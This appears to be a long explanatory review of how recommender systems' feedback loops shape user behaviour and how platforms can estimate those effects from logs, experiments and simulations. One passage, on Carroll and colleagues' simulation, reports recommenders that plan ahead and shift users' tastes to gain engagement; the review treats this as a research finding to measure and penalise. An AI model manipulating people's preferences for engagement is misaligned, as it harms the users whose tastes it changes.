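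Even perfectly separate data would leave out changes that happen only after a full launch. Zheng and Zhao describe a new thumbnail format at Roblox that showed no significant benefit in two rounds of tests but a consistent benefit after each launch. Creators had updated their thumbnails to suit the new format, which they had little reason to do while few people could see it. Changes to the ranking objective also produced small gains in tests and larger ones after launch. Zheng and Zhao give no figures for these cases, and something else could have changed between the test and the launch.

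### Separating what users learn

An effect can grow or shrink during a long test for several reasons. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of user learning: novelty, where people try something because it is new and then lose interest, and primacy, where their engagement grows as they get used to it. Seasons and unrelated software updates can produce similar trends.

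*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a method that Google's search advertising team developed to isolate user learning. The team gives two groups of users different treatments for months, then gives both the same treatment and measures any difference that remains.

The result is available only at the end, so they added a group that can be measured every day. Each day, different members of this group get the new version for that day only, while the rest see the old one. Suppose the new version has more ads. People on the old version click on 10 ads per 100 searches, people trying the new one for a day click on 13, and people who have had it for three months click on 12. The immediate effect is three extra clicks per 100 searches, which learning has reduced to two.

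Hohnhold and colleagues used these methods to study "ads blindness", in which people become less inclined to click on ads. The companion paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that this depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on before. Across ten changes to Google's system, users' willingness to click gradually approached a new level. Partly because of such results, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and says this was good for both its business and users.

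The weeks after the sleep campaign were a test of this kind, since both groups were back under the same ranking rules. But a personalised recommender also stores data about each user, so the treated users' extra night use could have come from a change in the users themselves or from the data stored about them. Giving both groups the same software doesn't separate these two explanations.

To tell whether the system had learned or the users had changed, a platform could restore its records of a random half of the treated users to their state before the campaign. If the extra night use disappeared in that half, it came from what the system had learned, and if it continued, the users themselves had changed. The platform would have to measure this quickly, because the system would immediately start learning about those users again.

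### Netflix's frozen recommender

Netflix has run a long experiment in which one group of users kept the recommender as it was at the start, while another received every improvement that Netflix released. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, compared the two groups among 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025.

Viewing was less concentrated on a few hits with the updated recommender, although training on its own results might be expected to have the opposite effect, because popular titles produce the most data. Aridor and colleagues measured concentration by summing the squares of all titles' shares, which gives the probability that two randomly chosen plays are of the same title. This measure fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Viewing moved from the most popular 5% of titles to the rest of the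 more popular half, while the less popular half gained almost nothing.

People also watched for 0.37% more hours, and the number of different titles per person rose by 1.2%, so each person's viewing doesn't seem to have narrowed as concentration declined. The evidence on quality is mixed. People watched more titles for at least half an hour, but these made up a slightly smaller share of the titles they watched, perhaps because they cared less about the extra ones.

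Aridor and colleagues explain the shift with a model in which the recommender suggests hits when it can't predict well what someone wants. Better algorithms get more information out of the same data, so they do this less often. Moderately popular titles benefit most because they have enough viewers to learn from but aren't already easy to match.

The experiment measures the combined effect of new model designs, new inputs and new training methods. It doesn't isolate retraining, so it can't show how the feedback loop affects concentration when the algorithm stays the same. If the frozen version also trained on data from the updated one, the test would have had the shared-log problem too.

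In a second Netflix study, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimated how much viewing the recommendations cause. They fitted a model of viewing choices to data from two million US users, then checked it with an experiment in which they randomly made some categories more or less prominent and measured which titles people switched to. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the results. According to the model, engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix returned to the matrix factorisation it used a decade ago, by 12% if it recommended whatever was popular, and by 16% if it recommended at random.

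In the model, a user to whom Netflix recommends a title is much more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't get the recommendation. About 51% of the gap exists because Netflix recommends titles to people who would be more likely to watch them anyway. Another 7% is the effect that a recommendation would have on anyone, and 42% comes from choosing people on whom a recommendation has an unusually large effect.

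The 51%, like the convenience clicks on Amazon, could partly reflect tastes that earlier recommendations helped to form. Zielnicki and colleagues cite Heckman, but say they are more interested in how preferences develop than in separating state dependence from lasting differences between people.

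## When do old logs reveal what a new ranking model would do?

Netflix could check its model of viewing against an experiment, but platforms have more ideas for new rankers than they can test on users, so engineers would like to predict from existing logs how people would react to an untried ranker. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove when this is possible for people's immediate reactions to a prediction. Without extra assumptions, logs from a ranker with no randomness are not enough, however many there are. A platform can get around this by adding some randomness to its predictions and recording them.

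### A prediction that changes its own outcome

In their model, each person has features $X$, the platform turns these into a prediction $\hat Y$, and the outcome $Y$ depends on both:

$$X \to \hat Y \to Y, \qquad X \to Y.$$

Suppose $X$ is the interest in cooking that a user reported at sign-up, and $Y$ is the number of minutes of cooking videos the user watches today. When the platform predicts more minutes, it places cooking videos higher in the feed, and the user watches more of them.

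The model assumes that predictions don't change anyone's features. It also assumes that a ranker affects people only through its predictions, so two rankers that make the same prediction for someone have the same effect on that person.

The aim is to learn

$$\mathcal M_Y(x,\hat y) = \mathbb E\big[Y \mid X=x,\ \mathrm{do}(\hat Y=\hat y)\big],$$

the average outcome for people with features $x$ if the platform sets their prediction to $\hat y$. The "do" marks an intervention. Without it, the formula would describe people who happened to get that prediction, and they may differ from everyone else. A platform that knew $\mathcal M_Y$ could forecast the effect of any new model by inserting its predictions.

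### What happens if the platform ignores the effect

Suppose a user watches $y = x + 0.5\hat y$ minutes, where $\hat y$ is the model's prediction, and the old model predicts $\hat y = x$. A user with $x = 10$ gets a prediction of 10 minutes and watches 15, and in the logs $y = 1.5x$ for everyone. If the platform switched to a new model, $\hat y = 2x$, it would predict 20 minutes for this user, who would then watch 20. But someone who learned only the relation between $x$ and $y$ from the old logs would still expect 15.

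The wrong model would also score better in a test on the old logs, because $1.5x$ fits them perfectly. In use, it would predict 15 minutes for this user, who would then watch 17.5.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove how large the forecasting error is when the prediction adds $\alpha\hat y$ to the outcome. Let $f_{\text{old}}$ and $f_{\text{new}}$ be the two models, neither of which involves chance. Someone trains a forecasting model on features and outcomes from the old one, and it fits those data perfectly. If the new model then replaces the old one, the forecasting model's loss rises by an amount $\Delta R$, where

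$$\frac{\mu}{2}\,\alpha^2 d^2 \;\le\; \Delta R \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\alpha^2 d^2, \qquad d^2 = \mathbb E\big[(f_{\text{old}}(x)-f_{\text{new}}(x))^2\big].$$

The constants $\mu$ and $\gamma$ are lower and upper limits on the curvature of the loss. For squared error both are 2, so the rise is exactly $\alpha^2 d^2$. In the example, $\alpha = 0.5$ and the two predictions for the user differ by 10, so the rise is $0.25 \times 100 = 25$, the square of the five-minute error.

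The lower limit matters more than the upper one because it means no amount of data can remove the error. The error disappears only if predictions have no effect or the two models make the same predictions. The second condition holds once retraining has reached a stable model.

### Why recording the prediction may not help

An obvious remedy is to record each prediction and use it as an extra input when training a model to forecast outcomes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this *predicting from predictions*. In the example, the platform would estimate $a$ and $b$ in $y = ax + b\hat y$. But the old model always predicted $\hat y = x$, so the logs determine only the sum $a + b = 1.5$.

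| Direct effect of $x$ | Effect of the prediction | Outcome in the old logs | Forecast for $\hat y = 2x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | $1.5x$ | $1.5x$ |
| 1 | 0.5 | $1.5x$ | $2x$ |
| 0.5 | 1 | $1.5x$ | $2.5x$ |

All three rows fit the old logs perfectly, but for the user with $x = 10$ they predict 15, 20 and 25 minutes under the new model. As with Pólya's urn, a billion more records would fit all three equally well.

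The same problem arises with any model that always gives the same prediction for the same features. Take the function

$$h(x,\hat y) = \mathcal M_Y(x, f_{\text{old}}(x)),$$

which ignores the prediction it receives and substitutes the old model's. It matches $\mathcal M_Y$ everywhere in the old logs but goes wrong once a new model predicts something that matters. The logs lack *overlap*: the old policy never did, for similar users, what the new policy would do.

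### Random predictions

The most reliable solution is to randomise the predictions. If the platform sometimes predicts 8 or 12 minutes for users with $x = 10$, they will watch 14 and 16 minutes on average, respectively. Raising the prediction by four minutes therefore adds two minutes of viewing, an effect of 0.5 minutes per predicted minute. This estimate requires no assumption about the shape of the relation, but it holds only for predictions that the old policy sometimes made. If the noise never exceeds two minutes, the logs contain no data on a prediction of 20 minutes for these users, and estimating how long they would watch requires assuming that the effect continues in a straight line.

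Some noise, such as the Laplace noise that platforms add to protect privacy, has no upper limit. Any user could then get any prediction, so in theory the logs identify the effect everywhere. In practice, with a noise scale of one minute, a user with $x = 10$ would get a prediction of 20 or more only about once in 44,000 times.

A platform can also make predictions without noise and randomise the decisions based on them, which works if the predictions affect people only through those decisions. Errors in measuring the features can help too, if their statistical pattern is known. A platform that only wants the best model from a simple family may not need to identify $\mathcal M_Y$. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a proof by Kim and Perdomo that data from a randomised predictor can be enough to find that model, however complicated people's reactions are.

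### A model more complex than the truth

Logs from a model without randomness can be enough if the model is more complex than the direct relation between features and outcome. Suppose the old model was $\hat y = x + 0.01x^2$, the direct effect of $x$ is known to be linear, and the logged outcomes follow $y = 1.5x + 0.005x^2$. The $x^2$ term in the outcome can have come only from the prediction, so the ratio of the $x^2$ coefficients, $0.005/0.01 = 0.5$, correctly gives the prediction's effect on the outcome.

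Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call such a model *overparameterised*, although the word usually means a model has more parameters than it needs to fit its data. Their theorem requires that the direct effect and the prediction's effect add together, and that the prediction's effect is linear. The direct effect must also come from a known class of functions, and the deployed model must not be a multiple of any function in that class.

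The result depends entirely on knowing that class. If the direct effect were $1.5x + 0.005x^2$ and predictions had no effect, the logs would look identical. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider the condition natural because modern models are so large. But engineers use large models partly because they think people's behaviour is complicated, so a ranker's size is weak evidence that the true behaviour is simpler than the model.

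### Predictions with only a few levels

The other solution uses predictions that change in steps. Suppose the platform predicts 10 minutes for users with $x$ of at least 8, and zero for everyone else. Users just below the threshold watch about 8 minutes and users just above it watch about 13. Their interest in cooking is nearly the same, so the prediction must cause the five-minute jump. The prediction is constant on either side of the threshold, so the slope of watch time against $x$ there gives the direct effect of $x$.

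Economists call this a *regression discontinuity design*. To apply the result to all users, the platform must assume that the two effects add together, that the features vary continuously and that their direct effect is smooth. If a video's placement affects keen cooks more than other users, the effects don't add together, and the jump measures the effect of placement only for users near the threshold. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend changing a model in small steps instead of relying on forecasts for a very different one.

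### A test with census data

They tested these results on census data about the incomes of nearly 200,000 Californians. The features, such as age and education, were real, but people's reactions to the predictions were simulated. The old model predicted income from the features. The new one was trained on randomly shuffled incomes, so its predictions were very different.

When the old model was linear and had no randomness, adding the prediction as an input made the forecasts worse. The direct effect and the prediction's effect could not be separated using the logs, and the fitted model attributed both to the prediction. In the cooking example, the fitted model has $a = 0$ and $b = 1.5$. For the user who would watch 20 minutes under the new model, it forecasts 30, while a model without the extra input forecasts 15. If predictions had no effect, the simpler model would be exactly right and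 the other would still be off by 10 minutes.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the three remedies: adding random noise to the old predictions, giving the old model squared and interaction terms, and rounding its output to four levels. With any one of them, and with the prediction as an input, the forecasts were as accurate as those of a model trained on data from the new model itself. Even a little noise was enough when training data were plentiful. With only 5,000 records, errors grew and became more variable as the new model differed more from the old one.

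These tests show that ordinary machine learning can find the effect when the conditions hold. The researchers built those conditions into the simulation, so the tests can't measure how often they hold on a real platform.

### From predictions to positions

A ranker's scores affect people only by determining what appears on the screen and where. Doubling every score would leave the order, and so everyone's feed, unchanged. The distance between old and new rankers should therefore measure differences in exposure, not in scores.

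*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines the *causal effect of position* as how much less often people choose the top item when it is swapped with the second. A platform can estimate this effect without an experiment by using a regression discontinuity design, which compares items that nearly tied in score but landed in different slots. If two videos score 0.801 and 0.799, they are almost equally good matches, but one gets the first slot and the other the second. Over many such pairs, the difference in clicks estimates the effect of the slot. The method applies only to near ties between neighbouring slots, so it is little help in predicting the effect of a new ranker that would move a video from 400th place to first.

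A single video's score also doesn't determine its position, since that depends on the scores of its rivals. The log must therefore cover the whole list. To forecast a new ranker's effects, a platform would want to record:

- the user's features as they were when the system ranked the items;
- the scores of the candidates, and the version of the model and rules that ordered them;
- the position of every item shown, whether or not the user reacted;
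- any random choices, the alternatives and their probabilities.

Public datasets seldom contain this information, and the last piece is hard to obtain even for platforms. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) explain that many systems draw an item at random without ever calculating its probability, which would take a lot of computation for a large catalogue. They propose recording just one item that the system could have shown but didn't, and how likely it was to be chosen relative to the item shown.

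For example, suppose the system chose at random between showing someone a funny cooking video and a serious one, with odds of three to one. That choice is a small experiment on one person. We can average many such experiments across people, with suitable weights, to estimate how much more people watch when the system picks the funny video. This works even if unrecorded factors influenced both people's tastes and which pair of videos the system considered.

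The estimate is narrower than a forecast for a new ranker. It covers only the pairs that the current system produces, and it includes the effects of everything else that tends to differ between funny and serious videos in those pairs. A new ranker might consider quite different pairs.

A platform can evaluate a whole ranker by showing a small share of users items chosen uniformly at random. Athey and colleagues describe a method that keeps only the records in which the random item matches what the new ranker would have chosen. The click rate in those records is an unbiased estimate of the new ranker's immediate click rate. But with 100 candidates, only about one record in 100 matches, so a recommender with millions of items would have to randomise within a shortlist.

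### Features that are themselves past behaviour

In the cooking example, $X$ comes from a questionnaire at sign-up, which later recommendations can't change. Real recommenders rely mostly on what people have watched. A week after a new ranker starts, users will have different histories than they would have had under the old one, so the assumption that predictions don't affect features fails.

Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, allow for this. If $x_t$ is what someone watches in week $t$ and $u_t$ is what the platform recommends, their model is

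$$x_t = f(x_{t-1}) + g(u_{t-1}) + \xi_t, \qquad u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t-1}),$$

where $\xi_t$ stands for outside influences such as news. The aim is to learn $g$, the effect of recommendations on later viewing. Cheng and colleagues prove that logs can identify it without any randomness in the recommender if outside shocks hit viewing in two successive weeks. The shocks must be varied enough to produce any level of viewing, and the platform must respond to them.

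Suppose the price of Bitcoin jumps and some users watch many videos about it. The following week, other events change what people watch, and some of these users end up watching as much about Bitcoin as users who ignored the price jump. The recommender still offers the first group more Bitcoin videos because it gives some weight to its own earlier recommendations. The two groups now have the same current viewing but different recommendations, so the difference in what they watch next estimates the effect of the recommendations. If only one of these two shocks had occurred, current viewing and recommendations could be so closely correlated that no such comparison would be possible.

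The crucial assumption is that last week's viewing affects next week's only through this week's viewing and recommendations. If the price jump gave people a lasting interest in Bitcoin that this week's viewing doesn't reflect, the method would attribute that interest to the recommender. Cheng and colleagues suggest including long-term habits in $x_t$, which helps only if the platform can measure them.

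Taking more history into account makes this assumption safer but reduces overlap. Cheng and colleagues show this with American avocado sales, treating the price as the platform's action. They classed prices and sales as high or low. When they matched periods on the previous period's sales, every group included both high and low prices. When they matched on nine earlier periods, 26% of the data had histories with no high-price case. Users of a recommender have far more than two kinds of history, so matches would run out much sooner.

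### Effects that spread or accumulate

Predictions about one person may also affect how much their friends watch. Suppose a user watches 0.5 minutes more for each minute added to their own prediction, and 0.2 minutes more for each minute added to their friends' average prediction. Raising only one user's prediction by a minute in an experiment would increase that user's viewing by 0.5 minutes, but a new ranker that raised everyone's predictions by a minute would increase it by 0.7.

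Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that ordinary logs can have an advantage here. If friends are so alike that they always get the same predictions, a model trained on those logs will attribute both effects to the user's own prediction and estimate 0.7. This still requires one of the conditions for separating the prediction's effect from that of the features. Adding independent random noise for each user would be a poor choice, because it would give friends different predictions and move the estimate back towards 0.5. A platform could instead add the same random noise for everyone in a group of friends.

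Effects that build up over time are harder to estimate. By randomising predictions, researchers can measure the effect of one prediction on people whose other recommendations came from the old ranker. One round of such data shows only the start of a slow effect.

Old logs show a new ranker's full effect only if some users happened to receive the whole sequence of recommendations it would have made. If each recommendation has a 1 in 20 chance of matching, ten in a row match about once in ten trillion times. Old logs can therefore be good evidence about the ranker's first day, but a platform can learn almost nothing from them about the third month unless it assumes a rule for how people change.

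### Testing whether there is an effect at all

Before trying to forecast how its predictions will affect user behaviour, a platform can check whether they affect it at all. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose assigning predictions at random, before training or releasing a model, and comparing the outcomes, a method they call Outcome Performativity A/B Detection (OPAB). Comparing people for whom a model predicted a click with people for whom it didn't can't establish the effect, because a good model gives different predictions to people who would have behaved differently anyway.

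If the outcome is a click, and its probability is $p_0$ after one prediction and $p_1$ after the other, they estimate that each group needs

$$N = 3.84 \times \frac{2(p_0+p_1)-(p_0+p_1)^2}{2(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

people for a test at the usual 5% level. Click rates of 50% and 60% would require about 190 people per group, while rates of 1% and 1.1% would require about 80,000. The formula is optimistic, because it puts the average result exactly on the threshold for significance. The test would therefore miss a real effect about half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly twice as many people. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the effects that are too small for a given sample its *regions of indistinguishability*.

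Their test on real users uses data from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random. They treated an item's position, left or right, as the prediction. Position affected clicks in the men's data ($p = 0.014$) but had no detectable effect in the women's data ($p = 0.87$). The effect in the men's data was tiny, and the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 recommendations.

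The result for women doesn't rule out an effect of position, because the method assumes that predictions affect everyone in the same way and would miss opposite effects that cancel out. The result for men shows that layout can change clicks, but this effect is immediate and needn't involve a change in taste. Gower-Winter and Krempl don't account for outcomes that take time to appear, such as a change in taste.

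### Limits on the error instead of a forecast

When logs can't identify the effect, a platform may still be able to put an upper bound on its forecasts' error. Rodemann and colleagues calculated such a bound for 60,147 Germans who had lost their jobs. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them, about 3%. Treating these changes as reactions to predictions, they showed with 95% confidence that a retrained model's error on the whole population would exceed its training error by at most about 0.3. This bound is loose, since always giving a 50% probability has an error of 0.69 on the same scale.

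Sample size accounted for about 0.01 of the limit, and the 3% who had changed accounted for the other 0.29. A larger sample would not reduce that 0.29 if the same share changed. The calculation is an illustration, because the researchers had no record of past predictions and some people's circumstances would have changed anyway. For the tightest guarantee, Rodemann and colleagues recommend keeping the model trained before anyone had reacted and using the later data only to estimate how strongly people react.

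A platform that knows how strongly people can react to a model can sometimes reject a new one without trying it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that calculates the new model's loss on current data and then allows for the largest change that using it could cause. In the earlier example of clicks on a cooking video, the stable model had a loss of 0.179. A model that predicts 50% for everyone has a loss of 0.25 on the same data, and people's reactions could change this by at most 0.067. The platform can rule this model out because its loss in use would be at least 0.183, which is higher than the stable model's.

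The optimal model in that example, which exaggerates its predictions, has a loss of 0.197 on current data. Reactions could change this by up to 0.033 in either direction, so its loss in use could be anywhere from 0.163 to 0.230. Its actual loss in use is 0.170, lower than the stable model's, but the platform couldn't know this without trying the model or randomising some predictions.

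## How well do learned user models and simulations forecast the loop?

A platform could try to learn from its logs how people change, instead of assuming a rule. Carroll and colleagues did this in the most direct attempt so far to forecast shifts in preferences before a launch, but they tested their method only on simulated users.

### Learning how tastes change from choices

Their model follows the same pattern as De Pasquale and colleagues' equations. Each user has a hidden state $z_t$, which includes the user's current preferences $u_t$. In each round, the recommender shows a *slate* $s_t$, a list of items. The user chooses one item, $x_t$, and the state then changes in a way that depends on the slate.

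To get from choices to preferences, Carroll and colleagues assume a choice rule:

$$P(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \;\propto\; P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta\, x^\top u_t}.$$

Here $P(s_t = x)$ is the item's share of the slate, $x^\top u_t$ is its value to the user, and $\beta$ measures how consistently people choose what they value. Suppose half the slate is cooking and half is sport, and the user values cooking one unit more. They choose cooking 73% of the time if $\beta = 1$ and 88% of the time if $\beta = 2$.

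A neural network takes the place of a rule for how the state changes. It reads the slates and choices so far and produces a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice rule turns this into a prediction of what the user will choose from the next slate:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t+1}, x_{0:t}) = \sum_{u} P(x_{t+1} \mid u, s_{t+1})\, P(u \mid s_{0:t}, x_{0:t}).$$

Training adjusts the network until it gives a high probability to the choices that users actually made. To forecast the effect of a new policy, Carroll and colleagues run the model forward:

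1. The network reads a user's history and estimates their next preferences.
2. The new policy picks a slate, given the same history.
3. The program draws a choice at random from the predicted probabilities.
4. It adds the slate and the choice to the history, as if they had really happened, and returns to the first step.
5. After many such runs, it averages the estimated preferences in each round.

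From the second round on, the network bases its predictions partly on simulated choices, so its errors can build up. The new policy may also produce histories unlike any in the logs.

The forecast also depends on the choice rule. If a user's share of cooking choices rises from 73% to 88%, the value they place on cooking may have doubled, or they may be choosing more consistently, with $\beta$ rising from 1 to 2. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different beliefs about preferences can imply the same choices. This ambiguity caused little trouble in their tests because they restricted the network's estimates to mixtures of a few bell-shaped curves.

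### What the learned model got wrong

In the simulation, tastes are directions on a circle, and most users start near 130 degrees. Users gradually adopt tastes they expect their feed to satisfy. They also choose more consistently when their tastes are near 80 degrees, and especially near 270 degrees, so a recommender gets more engagement from them there. Under random recommendations, most users drift towards 80 degrees, while the trained recommenders move them towards 270. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a system that plans ahead would act on its incentive to change people, and that not every real setting will be like this.

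The network trained on 7,500 of the 10,000 logged sequences, each ten rounds long. On the rest, it estimated preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rule for how users change. It also roughly reproduced the drift under purely random recommendations, a policy that had not produced the logs. That test was fairly easy, though, because the logging policy chose among many kinds of slate at random in half the sequences and showed the random policy's own slate 80% of the time in the other half. Logs from a working ranker would be much less varied.

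The summed score below is engagement plus the value of the same choices under each of the two baselines described earlier: users' initial tastes and their tastes under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | Summed score, true rule | Summed score, learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 9.69 | not reported |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 16.05 | 14.87 |

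The penalised recommender had the highest summed score, 16.05, as expected, because it was trained to maximise that score. The result shows that the penalty worked as intended, but whether users were better off depends on whether the score measures what is good for them.

The learned model correctly rated the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. But it rated the unpenalised recommender, which shifted users most, too favourably, and it narrowed the gap between the two from 9.7 points to 6.0. It also estimated the unpenalised recommender's engagement at 5.58, barely above the penalised one's, when the actual figure was 7.49. A platform relying on this model would have underestimated both how much engagement it could gain by changing its users and how much it would change them.

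A real platform would probably also train its new recommender inside the learned model, to avoid experimenting on people. When Carroll and colleagues did this without the penalty, the model predicted the resulting engagement almost exactly (6.49 against a true 6.40), but it predicted a summed score of 7.17 when the true one was 3.36. Most of that error came from misjudging the tastes users would have had under random recommendations. The induced preference shift depends on this baseline, which nobody observes, so a model can forecast engagement well and still be badly wrong about the shift.

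### Simulating the platform as well

Carroll and colleagues forecast how a fixed recommendation policy would affect users. Other researchers simulate the users, the recommender and its training together to follow the feedback loop over many retrainings. They usually write the rules for simulated user behaviour by hand.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) is an influential early example. It simulates 100 invented users with fixed tastes. Each round, every user picks one item based on its place in the list and a nearly accurate estimate of how much they would enjoy it. Position matters so much that a user picks the tenth item over the first only if they expect to enjoy it more than six times as much.

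When a recommender trained only once, similar users briefly consumed more of the same items than they would have under ideal recommendations, but the excess soon disappeared. When it retrained every round, the excess kept growing, without a matching gain in enjoyment. This happened under every recommender except the random one. Since tastes never change in this simulation, the feedback loop alone can make people behave more alike. Chaney and colleagues report that the results also held under other rules for how an item's position affects users' choices.

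In *T-RECS* (2021), Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues rebuilt this simulation from the published description. They found the same general pattern but not the same numbers. They couldn't tell, for instance, whether a new item inserted into a user's list should stay there, and such details turned out to be critical. The original paper also gives the length of a run as 1,000 rounds, while the training schedules it describes add up to 100. Of 15 simulation studies that Lucherini and colleagues reviewed, 12 used their own software. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) argues that such varied methods and poor documentation limit how far the results generalise.

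### When real histories don't supply real tastes

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates two years of consumption, starting from Amazon purchases by 1,021 people and the listening histories of 366 people on the music site Last.fm. The simulation uses eight recommendation algorithms, retrained monthly. The *adoption rate*, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the probability that a user picks from the recommendations instead of choosing independently.

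The simulations were meant to explain why some studies find that recommenders make each person's consumption more diverse, while others find that they narrow it. On Last.fm, simulated users with higher adoption rates ended the two years with more diverse listening. On Amazon the differences were small. But within each run, individual diversity fell over time at every adoption rate. Users who followed recommendations more often started from a higher level of diversity but still declined. A study that compares only the end states would therefore find that recommendations broaden people's consumption, while one that follows the same users over time would find that they narrow it.

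However, the adoption rates include zero, so recommendations alone can't explain the decline. A likely explanation is the rule for independent choices, which draws 40% of a user's options from what is popular with everyone, 40% from the user's own past favourites and only 20% from items that are new to them. Within those options, an item's value depends on its popularity, its rarity and chance. A jazz lover therefore has no more interest in an unfamiliar jazz musician than in an equally popular country singer. The real data determine where each user starts and how much they consume, but the assumed rule determines most of what happens next.

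The measure of diversity also affects the result. Barlacchi and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, which is zero when a person has consumed every item in their history equally often and rises as their consumption becomes more uneven. Someone who has played two artists 50 times each scores zero, which counts as maximum diversity. If they then play a third artist once, their score rises to 0.32 and they count as less diverse. Part of the measured decline could therefore come from people trying new items.

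The effect on the whole market varied by algorithm and dataset. With one algorithm on Amazon, the Gini coefficient of total purchases rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, so purchases became concentrated on very few items. On Last.fm the changes were fairly small.

### Restaurants in four cities

*Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) simulates how restaurant recommendations affect whom people sit near in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. The simulation takes the daily schedules of 4,000 to 8,000 residents per area from phone location data and uses a recommender to choose the restaurant for every food trip. The recommender suggests up to 20 places that are within reach and not full, and it retrains every week for three years on the previous four months of visits.

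They measure segregation by the incomes of the people around each resident. If $\tau_{iq}$ is the share of person $i$'s exposure that comes from income quarter $q$, then

$$S_i = \frac23 \sum_{q=1}^{4} \left|\tau_{iq} - \tfrac14\right|.$$

This is 0 for an even mix and 1 for someone who meets only one income group. A person whose company is 40% from one quarter and 20% from each of the others scores 0.2. In Boston, the residents' actual visits gave an average of 0.291, and the simulated recommenders produced these results:

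| What the ranking uses | Accuracy on past visits | Segregation | Restaurants unvisited, trained once | Restaurants unvisited, retrained weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own visits | 0.322 | 0.353 | 15.1% | 45.8% |
| Similar restaurants | 0.308 | 0.283 | 5.1% | 21.0% |
| Similar people | 0.271 | 0.225 | 19.3% | 61.8% |
| Everyone's usual next stop | 0.066 | 0.182 | 12.0% | 47.1% |

The more accurate algorithms left people more segregated in all four areas, and the most accurate one left them 15% to 21% more segregated than they really were. It sends people back to places they already know. This makes it accurate, because people often do return, but it also keeps them around the same people. Accuracy itself is probably not the cause, because a neural network that the researchers also tried in Boston was much less accurate than the algorithm based on similar people (0.180), but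 produced almost the same segregation (0.224).

Retraining caused 55% to 75% of the loss of visits, depending on the area and the algorithm. In Boston, for example, the first algorithm left 45.8% of restaurants unvisited with retraining and 15.1% without it, so retraining accounted for 67% of the loss. A restaurant that gets no visits for four months disappears from the training data, and the system stops recommending it.

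These figures assume that people follow a recommendation on every food trip. Nobody finds a new restaurant by walking past it, so one that has dropped out of the data can't return. When Weng and colleagues let people follow recommendations on only 25% to 75% of trips in Boston, fewer restaurants lost all their visits, but the algorithms ranked in the same order on segregation. The ranking of the algorithms is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the losses. A restaurant counted as unvisited may also still have customers, because the count covers only the simulated residents, and another 65,000 to 291,000 people in each area keep going where they actually went.

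The simulation has no preference loop, since how much residents like each restaurant never changes. It therefore can't show whether three years of eating in familiar places would make people less willing to try new ones.

### Language models as users

A language model can simulate a user without an explicit rule for how users choose. Researchers give it a description of a person and their history, show it a page of recommendations and ask what the person would do next. The simulation still relies on assumptions about how people choose, but they are harder to inspect. *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems* (2026) points out that researchers can't easily tell why a simulated user made a choice, or how much it depended on the prompt's wording or the model used.

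*AlignUSER* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model on records of real sessions. The model first learns to predict which page follows each action. It then compares what the person did with alternatives, and learns to explain and reproduce the person's choice. In one test, each simulated user had to identify which of 20 items their real counterpart had interacted with. When the person had interacted with half of the items, the basic version was right 82% of the time for films. When the person had interacted with only one in ten, it was right 71% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. The figures are also hard to reconcile, because the reported precision and recall would imply an accuracy of about 93%.

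Simulated users also differ from people in ways that could mislead a platform. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who worked through tasks with an AI assistant. The simulated users were too cooperative, too similar to each other and rarely frustrated, and they gave more positive feedback than people did. As a result, assistants succeeded more often with them. The tasks didn't involve recommendation, but a simulated user who rarely gets frustrated would be a poor guide to when real users will leave an app. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) criticises a standard test for such assistants because its simulated user can't give up on the goal.

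In simulations of recommenders, *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that a trait meant to control only how long a simulated user browses also changed what the user liked. This distorted the satisfaction scores that researchers use to compare recommenders. The flaw is serious for forecasts of the preference loop because, if a new ranker made simulated users browse longer, the simulation might show their tastes changing too, even if real people would only scroll more.

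The simulated users in *AlignUSER* remember what they have seen, so earlier recommendations can affect their later choices. Checking that they change as people do is much harder. As with Pólya's urn and fixed tastes, a close match to real people's choices would not show whether the model represents their tastes as existing beforehand or as formed by the recommendations.

### Has a simulator forecast a field result?

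The closest that users simulated with language models have come to forecasting is a test on past experiments. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) took 55 A/B tests that had compared recommendation strategies by the number of pages people visited. It created a simulated user for each real one, using only information from before the test, and checked whether the simulation ranked the strategies as the real test had. The simulation's rankings agreed with the real results better than those of the other simulators the paper tried.

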